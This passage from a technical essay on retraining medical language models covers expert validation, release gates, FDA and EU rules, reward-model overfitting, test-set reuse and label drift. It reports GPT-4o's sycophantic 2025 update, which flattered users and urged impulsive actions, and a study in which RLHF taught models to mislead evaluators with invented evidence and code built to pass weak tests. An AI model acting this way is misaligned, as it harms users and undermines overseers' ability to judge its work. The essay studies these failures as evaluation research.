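One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The rule also assumes that the experts notice every failure. If they catch only three in four dangerous answers, the limit after a sample with no recorded failures is 4/n. The trials must also be independent, so ten answers to each of 50 prompts don't count as 500 trials, because a policy that gets a prompt wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

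A clean result applies only to the policy that wrote the answers. Retraining produces a different policy, so developers have to start counting again. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 every week would keep more than six pharmacists busy full time. Developers can reduce this work by retraining often but releasing rarely, with a small test after each round and a large one before each release.

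Published expert reviews are usually much smaller than this. In the study of heart questions by Ahmadi and colleagues, the unsafe rate of under 2% came from one answer out of 56, and the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 9.4%. The clinician also judged that 8 of the 56 answers (14.3%) could cause serious to life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input.

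The second figure is the better guide for a system that patients use alone, since they may well act without asking a doctor. The paper's abstract mentions only the first. The most common fault, found in nine answers, was not asking for clinical details. Five answers missed the need for an emergency referral and four gave false reassurance, while only one contained an incorrect fact. Validators who only checked each statement for accuracy would have missed most of these problems. The clinician reviewed only the trained model, so the ratings can't show whether training made it safer.

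### Keeping or reverting a round

At a release gate, people use stated evidence to decide whether to keep, revert or deploy the result of a round. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such gates in the training of a trillion-parameter medical model. An AI agent plans each round, trains a candidate model, tests it on medical benchmarks, looks for patterns in the failures and writes new training examples to correct them. A person approves the plan before training, then inspects the results and decides what happens next. The rounds revise training data for the policy rather than for a reward model, but the decision at the end is the same kind.

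In one round, the developers tried to stop the model from leaving out points that HealthBench's rubrics required. The round raised the average score from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on a set of harder questions. But scores on the paper's "degraded subset" fell by 0.252 and 0.508, and the developers reverted the round.

In one of the paper's examples, the original model could not identify a drug called Erostin, while the new one correctly named its active ingredient, the antihistamine ebastine. In another, the original model gave the correct billing codes for sciatica, but the new one dropped the last digit of a code and scored zero. Reverting the round recovered the correct billing codes but lost the correct answer about Erostin.

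A rule that kept any round with a higher average would have kept this round. The same rule would have been good enough for another benchmark, MedXpertQA, where all three rounds the developers reverted had lowered the score. The human decision therefore made the most difference when the average improved but the detailed results got worse.

The paper doesn't define the degraded subset, so the evidence behind the decision is less clear than it looks. If the developers formed the subset from questions on which scores had fallen, a decline was guaranteed and could be due to chance, since any two versions of a model will score differently on some questions. The size of the subset would then matter as much as the size of the decline, but the paper doesn't report how many questions it contained. The gate would be stronger if developers named the critical subsets before training, such as questions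 about high-risk drugs or children, and set the largest acceptable decline for each.

In the next round, the developers removed repetitive text from the new examples, added cleaner ones and shortened the training. Scores rose to 0.634 and 0.372, and the developers kept this version. They don't report how it did on the subset that had led them to reject the previous one.

Cura 1T was not trained on benchmark questions, but its benchmark results are not fully independent validation. The agent studied failures on those benchmarks to decide what training examples to write, and the scores were also used to help decide which rounds to keep. The paper therefore calls the round-by-round results "development measurements". Using the same test repeatedly in this way can make progress look better than it is.

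Approval of individual rounds also doesn't amount to approval of the released model, which the developers trained on the combined data from all the successful rounds. Its success rate on tasks involving electronic health records was 94.0%, compared with 97.3% for the best single-round model. Chen and colleagues state that strong benchmark scores do not establish that the model is safe for unsupervised clinical use. Establishing this would require experts to read the released model's own answers.

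### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025 and made the opposite choice. An update to GPT-4o had made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automatic evaluations before the release generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

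OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process, so the testers' impressions were its only grounds for holding back the update. It released the model and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the model was clearly not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the model. OpenAI could reverse the rollout quickly because it still had an earlier version ready to use. A medical developer would also need an earlier version ready, although a few days of wrong dosing advice could do much more damage.

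Part of the problem was that the user tests were not independent of the training reward. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's tests on small groups of users also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a policy trained on their ratings will learn to flatter them, and the flattery will raise its scores in tests based on the same ratings. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so their doubts were more informative than another favourable score from users.

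OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward was only one of several causes. The developers had separately tested changes to the handling of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A release gate should therefore test the complete model that users will receive, even if each change did well alone.

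There is still a reasonable argument for the original decision. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and noted that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. Among hundreds of signals, a few will look bad by chance. If every update makes at least one tester uneasy, a rule that lets any doubt block a release would block every update.

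But a vague doubt can justify a short delay without justifying a permanent veto. OpenAI's testers had only an impression, which is much easier to overrule than the scores that supported the Cura 1T developers' concern. To get evidence, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, written a few hundred prompts in which agreeing with the user would do harm, and compared the old and new models on them.

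After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the only evidence of them is qualitative and user results look good.

### What regulators ask of retrained systems

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This would be impractical for a system that developers retrain every few weeks. The agency therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing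 and testing them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan has to follow that plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance, reissued in August 2025, recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the people developing the system, set the acceptance criteria in advance, and explain how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data. If a change fails for a reason they can't resolve, they should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

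Each new version should be compared with both the original and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each round is allowed to lose up to one percentage point against the previous round, ten rounds could lose ten points without any version failing a test.

These plans suit narrow changes better than open-ended ones. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. One of its examples is software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. The manufacturer could extend it to new smartphones under a plan that specified the camera requirements, but a version for patients would need a new submission. Retraining a dosing model on new comparisons might fit a plan if the goal were better accuracy on the same questions. But fine-tuning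 a language model can change any of its answers, including ones the plan doesn't cover.

Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not yet use these plans, according to a research letter in JAMA Health Forum that covers 2023 to 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports this in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Interest among regulators is growing, however. An international forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting such plans in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

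The rules for medical devices built on generative AI, such as language models, are not yet settled. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. The paper does not change policy (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). The agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

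*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one idea under discussion, which is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The rule of three gives this idea some support. Even 3,000 flawless answers before release can't rule out a failure rate of one in 2,000, at which a large service would produce many failures every month. But monitoring works only if somebody recognises the failures. A patient who falls ill after taking methotrexate every day on a model's advice may never connect the illness with that advice, and even if they do, the harm has already happened.

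The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the European Union's AI Act, covers the loop between outputs and training data in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will feed into the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as they can, and take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review.

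Retraining in rounds creates this kind of loop because the policy's outputs become the next round's comparisons. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that stays fixed between releases and changes only when developers replace it. The clause also sets no numerical limit on bias and requires no particular test. Developers trying to comply could include questions and answers from outside the loop in every validation set, since a test made entirely from the policy's own outputs can't show which kinds of answers the policy no longer produces.

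## Overfitting to labels and to validators

Retraining in rounds can fail even if developers stop each round before overoptimisation sets in. The reward model may memorise the comparisons it trains on, especially when experts have supplied only a few hundred. If developers use the same validation set and the same experts in every round, the system may also end up suiting those items and experts better than it suits patients.

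### Pairs that people compare only once

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) traced overfitting in reward models to rare comparisons. In their example, option 1 is truly one point better than options 2 and 3. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring option 3.

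When a question has only one comparison, training exaggerates its label. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen option 1 point higher than the other, 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5 points, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. With a thousand comparisons on the same question, some go each way, and the minority labels keep the gap from growing too far. With only one, no opposing label limits the gap, so enough training pushes it towards infinity. If a tired pharmacist mislabels the only pair about taking methotrexate with the antibiotic trimethoprim, a dangerous combination, the reward model can become nearly certain of the wrong answer.

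Zhu and colleagues' remedy gradually replaces each label with a blend of the label and the reward model's own prediction. Options that people have compared many times still get accurate scores, while rare comparisons have little effect. This makes the remedy poorly suited to safety-critical work, where the rare comparisons may be the ones experts worked hardest to find. Asking two more pharmacists to label the trimethoprim pair would be safer than training the reward model to disregard it.

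### One pass or several

Each extra pass over the same comparisons makes the reward model more likely to memorise them. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for one pass because it tended to overfit after that. At first it overfitted even within one pass. A labeller who ranks nine outputs produces 36 comparisons, with each output in eight of them, so a single pass over shuffled comparisons trained on every output eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. *Llama 2* also reports using one pass, because longer training could cause overfitting in earlier experiments.

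*Command A* (2025), from Cohere, reports a similar problem, in which a second pass over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". *HelpSteer3* (2025) reports training for only one pass for the same reason, even though the dataset was small and the model could have used more training.

However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) points to several recent projects that got strong results with two or more passes. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes training for 30 to 50 passes over 2,835 examples, then keeping the version that did best on separate development data.

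Stopping at the version that scores best on held-out data is sensible, but it uses that data many times, and the chosen version may not be the safest reward model to optimise. When Coste and colleagues trained small reward models for five passes over the data, the one with the highest validation loss did not suffer overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

### What reward models memorise

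To measure memorisation pair by pair, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model on different subsets of the same data. Each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from the other five. They calculated:

memorisation = average probability of the human's choice with the pair in training − average probability without it

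If the copies trained on a pair give the human's choice a 95% probability and the other copies give it 40%, the score is 0.55. The researchers computed this score for about 58,000 pairs in one public dataset of conversations and 137,000 in another.

Most pairs needed little memorisation. In the first dataset, many of the pairs that needed a lot were those in which the person had preferred a very brief answer. The reward models had learned that long, compliant answers are better, and they memorised the exceptions. On new pairs, they applied the general rule. A medical reward model could similarly memorise that a short, urgent warning is the right reply to someone who has taken methotrexate daily, then score a long, reassuring reply higher when the question is about a different drug.

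The reward models also picked up details of how each dataset was made. In one dataset, they relied on signs of which of 21 language models had written an answer. In the other, they did noticeably worse on unseen pairs from users with less formal education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A random split puts the same language models, and often the same users, in both training and test data, so it can make a reward model look more accurate than it would be on data from other models and users.

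Verhoeven and colleagues therefore suggest holding out whole groups of users or all the answers from certain models. A medical developer could hold out every label from one hospital, every answer from one version of the policy and every question about one drug. The evidence is correlational, and individual scores are noisy because each pair was absent from only five copies. However, such a test requires no extra labels.

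### Continuing from old weights

Developers can save time by starting each round's reward model from the previous round's weights, which is called a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that a warm start can make a model less accurate on new data. They trained one image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and another on all of it from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but on new images the warm-started classifier was 74.4% accurate and the other 78.0%. When they added images in batches of 1,000, much as active learning adds labels in batches, the gap widened as the dataset grew.

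Their fix was to shrink the old weights and add a little random noise before each new stage:

new start = λ · old weight + noise

With λ at 0.5, a weight of 0.8 restarts near 0.4. Restarting this way closed most of the accuracy gap, and training was still faster than from a random start.

Despite these results, a reward model can still start from a pretrained language model, because the language model learned from different data. The equivalent of a fresh start is then to return to that pretrained checkpoint every round, as Wolf and colleagues did. It is unclear how much warm starts harm large pretrained models. Asghari and colleagues carried their reward model's weights forward after every small batch and got excellent results, although with a simulated labeller. Ash and Adams found almost no harm in logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. A reward model that updates only its last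 layer, as in the one-pass method of Li, Qian and colleagues, is mathematically a logistic regression, so warm starts should do it little harm.

Warm starts also make the reward model train on older comparisons more times. Suppose developers pool all their comparisons and make one pass over the pool each round. If they continue from the old weights, the model will have trained on the first round's comparisons ten times by the end of round 10, rather than once with a fresh start.

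### Twenty equally good reward models

Held-out comparisons can reveal memorisation, but they become less trustworthy each time developers use them to make a choice. Suppose developers train 20 reward models with different settings. Each would agree with pharmacists on 75% of comparisons in the long run, but the developers don't know that, so they test all 20 on the same 400 pairs. The typical error in each measured accuracy is:

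√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Suppose 20 reward models are each 75% accurate, and each is scored independently on 400 pairs. The highest score will usually be about 79%, which is about 1.9 standard errors above the average, but the model that achieved it would probably score about 75% on 400 new pairs. If a new reward model had to score at least 78% to be adopted, each of these models would have a 9% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes would be about 85%.

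The example assumes the reward models make independent mistakes. Models with the same pretraining and mostly the same comparisons make many of the same mistakes, so their scores vary less and luck contributes less to the best score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this as a reason years of reuse did so little damage to famous image benchmarks. When researchers built new test sets for two of them, scores fell, but the models that had done best on the old tests also did best on the new ones.

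That history is only mildly reassuring for medicine, because those benchmarks contain at least 10,000 test images each. With 10,000 pairs instead of 400, the best of the 20 reward models would appear to be only 75.8% accurate. Medical test sets are usually much smaller, and *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that the cost of these sets makes reuse tempting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises the most vigilance when stakes are high and datasets are small, as they are with pharmacists' labels.

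Reuse does more damage when developers change the system in response to results. If they see that the reward model failed three test items about kidney function and write training examples to correct those failures, its score on those items will probably improve more than its judgement of kidney questions in general. In the worst case, the error from reuse grows with the square root of the number of tests. If the models are chosen in advance, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, calls the guarantee for the adaptive case, where models depend on earlier results, exponentially worse.

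### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to answer many questions from one held-out set without giving much of it away. In their method, Thresholdout, developers never see the held-out items. They submit a reward model to a program, which works as follows:

1. It calculates the reward model's accuracy on the training comparisons and on the held-out comparisons.
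2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it reports the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a reward model has 78% accuracy in training and 77% on the held-out set, the program reports 78%, and the developers learn only that the two figures are close. A model with 90% in training and 76% on the held-out set has overfitted, so the program reports roughly 76% and reduces the budget. Since most answers reveal almost nothing about particular held-out items, developers can't easily tailor the next reward model to them.

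The number of questions the guarantee covers can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them expose overfitting. But the guarantee needs far more data than any panel of pharmacists could label. To answer 20 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 4.5 million held-out items, even with the smallest budget. The method may work with far fewer, since the formula covers the worst case, but the proof would no longer apply.

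With active learning, accuracy on the selected training comparisons may differ from accuracy on random held-out pairs even without overfitting, and the budget would then soon run out. Developers could avoid this by using a second random sample in place of the training comparisons.

### Fresh items, sealed sets and fewer questions

The most direct alternative is a new test set for every round. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total number of items needed over T rounds:

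items = T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in each round's result and δ is the chance that any round exceeds it. For ten rounds, an acceptable error of 5 points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the total is about 12,000 items, which would take a pharmacist 1,000 hours at five minutes per item. The paper calls this a costly baseline because the items are never reused for testing.

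A retraining loop can recover much of the cost of fresh test data, because developers need new comparisons for training anyway. They can test the reward model on a random batch in one round, then add that batch to the training data for the next. The Llama 2 developers also held out part of every weekly batch, but they kept it for testing instead of training on it later.

Before a release, developers also need a sealed set that nobody consults during development. Someone outside the team could hold it and report only whether the model passed. By the argument of Dwork and colleagues, such short answers help because they limit the number of possible sequences of results. Five pass-or-fail answers allow at most 32 sequences. If a test has a 0.1% chance of misleading the developers under any one sequence, the chance that they are misled is at most 3.2%. An exact score on 400 items can take 401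 values, so five scores allow about ten trillion sequences, too many for the argument to give any protection.

Even with a limit on questions, developers must decide what to do after a failure. If they revise the model and resubmit it until it passes, they repeat the mistake in the 20-model example. For small medical datasets, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* proposes tests that divide one overall chance of a false approval among successive versions of a model. A simpler rule would be to replace the sealed set after a fixed number of attempts.

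### When people approve more wrong answers

New items don't help if the policy has learned to write wrong answers that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs. They hired 35 people with reading experience, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

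For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model based on general human preferences and another against a reward model based on judgements of similar answers. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests. The last two columns below cover items that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
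|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

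A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts serious doubt on how typical these results are. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy had no way to learn which answers were right, so it could raise its reward only by sounding persuasive. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

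Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the newer setup but cut the passages again, though accuracy then barely rose above chance. The original result may have depended on the older model as well as the missing text. About a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, so the programming result is weakened, but it is not refuted, because they re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

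The original experiment is best read as showing what happens when a reward model isn't given the facts that decide whether an answer is right. This could easily happen in a hospital, where a pharmacist might check a patient's kidney function in a separate record before choosing between two doses. A reward model given only the question and the answers can't learn the real reason for that choice. Developers should give the reward model all the information the expert used.

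### Other experts, more time and better tools

Rotating experts helps reduce overfitting to individual quirks. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training data and 69.6% for the others, so only about 3 points depended on having trained on the same people's labels. Rotation does little about weaknesses that most people share. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering tests, the labels behind the reward models came from earlier projects, so the evaluators were new to the process. More than 70% of them still made more errors when judging the policy's answers after its training than before.

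More time probably helps, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. Their evaluators used the full three minutes allowed per question, which suggests that the limit mattered. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, although those people had not read a persuasive argument for the wrong option. More time per answer also means fewer answers reviewed. In 50 hours, a pharmacist can review 600 answers at five minutes each or 200 at fifteen.

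Developers could combine the two by giving 50 randomly chosen answers from each round to a second pharmacist with no time limit. If routine reviewers approve a growing share of the answers that the second pharmacist finds wrong, the policy is probably learning to produce errors that routine reviewers miss.

Tools help when they check something the policy has not already learned to satisfy. The programming evaluators could run the code and write their own tests. But in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the policy had trained on similar tests. The benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem, exposed the errors. A pharmacist with a dose calculator would face the same problem if the policy had trained against that calculator and learned to enter the wrong value for kidney function. Developers should keep some checks out of training, such as checking the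 answer's quotations against the original record.

### Whether fresh labels correct the problem

Each round of retraining brings new labels that can expose old mistakes, but this may not be enough to correct these problems. The Llama 2 developers suspected that their regular updates helped to keep reward scores in line with human preferences, but they didn't test the idea. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation, but their simulated labeller was correct by definition, so no policy could gain by fooling it.

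The objection holds for random mistakes. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, collecting ten comparisons instead of one would lower the chance that the worse option wins from 27% to about 3%. This works if developers collect new labels on the kinds of pairs where the old labels were wrong, and retrain the reward model from a fresh start so that it doesn't keep what it memorised.

Retraining on more comparisons fails when labellers choose the worse answer more often than the better one. If pharmacists are wrong about a certain kind of pair 20% of the time, 1,000 new comparisons give 800 votes for the better answer and 200 for the worse. If a persuasive policy raises their error rate to 55%, the better answer gets 450 votes and the worse gets 550, and each new batch strengthens the reward model's wrong preference. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved well over half of the model's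 wrong answers to questions after it was trained. They judged single answers instead of comparing pairs, but the result shows that experienced people's error rate can exceed 50% on some judgements.

New training labels also don't fix a test set that has been reused too often. If developers label 1,000 new comparisons every week but keep choosing the best reward model on the same 400 pairs, they will still select partly for models that scored well on those pairs by chance.

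## Drift from round to round

Developers can compare one round with the next only if scores, labels and outputs stay comparable. Drift is a change in what they mean or contain that nobody chose. Suppose the average score of a policy's methotrexate answers rises from 1.8 in round 3 to 2.6 in round 4. The policy may have improved, but any of four kinds of drift could produce the same rise:

| What drifts | How it could raise the average | How to test for it |
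|---|---|---|
| The scale of scores | The new reward model gives every answer a higher number | Score the stored round 3 answers with the new reward model |
| Labelling standards | Pharmacists have stopped objecting to missing warnings | Hide old pairs in the new batch and see whether the choices change in one direction |
| The mix of prompts and outputs | Round 4 has more easy questions | Compare the rounds topic by topic, using one reward model |
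| Habits passed on through training data | Answers have picked up a phrase that the reward model favours | Give old and new policies the same prompts and count the phrase |

Each test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. If the new reward model gives the stored round 3 answers an average of 2.3, then 0.5 points of the rise come from the reward model and only 0.3 from the answers.

Drift in scale and drift in standards can be hard to separate, because the reward model learns any change in the labels. A change in scale alone leaves the old answers ranked in the same order. If the order of some pairs has reversed, developers can show those pairs to pharmacists and check whether the pharmacists' choices have changed too.

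### How a cut-off changes its meaning

Suppose developers treat any score above 2 as safe, and two successive reward models score three answers as follows:

| Answer | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly dose with an overdose warning | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Weekly dose without a warning | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Daily dose | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The difference in score between any two answers is the same in both rounds, so the two reward models predict identical preferences. Comparisons determine only these differences, so training on them doesn't favor either set of scores, even though the answer giving the fatal daily dose now passes the cut-off.

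This problem affects uses that depend on the absolute score, such as safety filters, release thresholds and charts of progress. It doesn't affect policy training, because adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answers training favours.

The shift can also differ between prompts, since each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. To test how well cut-offs transfer between sets of prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, chose cut-offs that kept the top 30% of responses in half of a public dataset. For five of six reward models, the same cut-off kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a second dataset. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because the second dataset's responses came from different sources. Still, a cut-off's effect can change even before anyone retrains the model.

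The usual repair is to score a fixed set of outputs with both reward models and convert the new scores to the old scale:

converted score = old mean + (new score − new mean) × (old spread / new spread)

Spread here means the standard deviation. In the example, the mean rises from 2.33 to 3.83 and the spread stays the same, so the daily dose's score of 2.5 converts back to 1.0 and fails the cut-off again. The ratio of spreads corrects for stretched scores, which can occur, for instance, when a model trains for longer.

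A single conversion can't correct shifts that differ between prompts. Developers could instead subtract from each score the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores contained useful information about which prompts had received good answers, and the subtraction removed it. In a medical system, subtracting the average could make the least dangerous of several dangerous answers look acceptable.

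Absolute judgements are a better anchor for the reward scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models trained to match each prompt's average rating selected responses about 0.1 points better than those selected by models trained without that target. Safe RLHF similarly uses safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point of its cost model.

### When converting the scores is not enough

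Conversion assumes that the two models still rank outputs in nearly the same way. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with language models that they prompted to score research proposals. They compared successive versions from three model families and found a different problem in each:

- The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Conversion could largely correct the average.
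- The newer Gemma model was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and many proposals changed places. A conversion fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed.
- The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one.

Zhang and Yang recommend converting the scores in the first case, scoring everything again (or keeping the old model) in the second, and not using the new model in the third. If a reward model's ranking has changed, developers would also need experts to set a new cut-off.

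Retraining a reward model reorders some pairs even when the training data stays the same. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained reward models with the same settings, 15% to 19% of pairs changed order. Before attributing a changed ranking to new labels, developers should therefore retrain once on the old comparisons and count the pairs that change order.

Correcting the average can also make a filter less safe. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by an average of 133 points, and calibrating on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of that apparent decline.

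But decisions about individual essays were still poor. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Calibration cut the wrong failures to 10% and raised the wrong passes to 16%. That may be a good trade for essays, but in a safety filter each wrong pass lets a dangerous answer through.

### Changing standards

People's standards change partly because they learn what they want by looking at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift, based on a study in which nine practitioners graded a language model that extracted names from tweets. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of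 the items were proper nouns. Some grades were also falsely consistent, because one participant twice gave a bad grade only to match earlier ones.

It is worrying that the practitioners relaxed a rule to fit what the model usually did, because pharmacists who read hundreds of answers that never ask about kidney function might likewise come to accept the omission. Nine people using one tool can't show how common this would be among pharmacists.

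*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether such changes are real improvements or a form of overfitting to the outputs people happen to see. Its evaluators tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after reading outputs, and some of their earlier concerns became less prominent. An automatic grader can have a similar influence. Szymanski and colleagues observed teaching experts reword their criteria after seeing where a language model's scores differed from their own, though the edits were minor.

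A changed label can reflect a rater's inconsistency rather than drift. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was only moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect), but the average rose by just 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Most of the change was therefore individual inconsistency, which averages out over many labels. It still mattered for measuring progress, as the apparent gains of a system tuned to the first ratings disappeared after correcting for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea.

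Tiredness is another cause of drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 people, out of 2,571 who labelled everyday images, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They made up under 1% of the labellers, but a medical project may have only three pharmacists, so one tired pharmacist could supply a third of its labels.

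### Revising a standard on purpose

Some changes in standards are correct. If a new guideline rules out methotrexate for patients whose kidney function is below a certain level, an answer that pharmacists rightly preferred last year may now be wrong.

In a justified revision of the labeling standard, someone records the new rule, the reason and the date, and developers apply the rule to old and new labels alike. When the standard drifts unnoticed, nobody records the change, and the pool ends up containing labels made under two standards. Developers can distinguish drift from revision by having pharmacists relabel old pairs using the guideline that applied at the time. If the new choices still differ from the original labels in a consistent direction, the standard has drifted. Differences that appear only under the new guideline are due to the revision.

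After a revision, developers need to relabel every comparison whose label the new rule could reverse, including those in the validation set. If 400 of 10,000 comparisons involve methotrexate and kidney function, relabelling them at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole pool. Comparisons that depend on whether dosing is weekly or daily can keep their labels.

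When the labeling standard has drifted, the developers must first decide whether the old or the new standard is right. If the old one is right, they redo the affected labels collected since the drift began. If pharmacists have gradually become better at spotting a real danger, the newer labels are right, and the developers should write down the new standard and redo the older labels.

Carefully worded questions may make reviewers' standards less likely to drift between rounds. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers differed in strictness on matters of degree, such as how long a pause was too long, but hardly at all on events, such as whether a video froze. Reviewers will probably label answers more consistently when asked "Does the answer specify weekly dosing?" than when asked "Is the warning strong enough?"

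### A changing mix of questions

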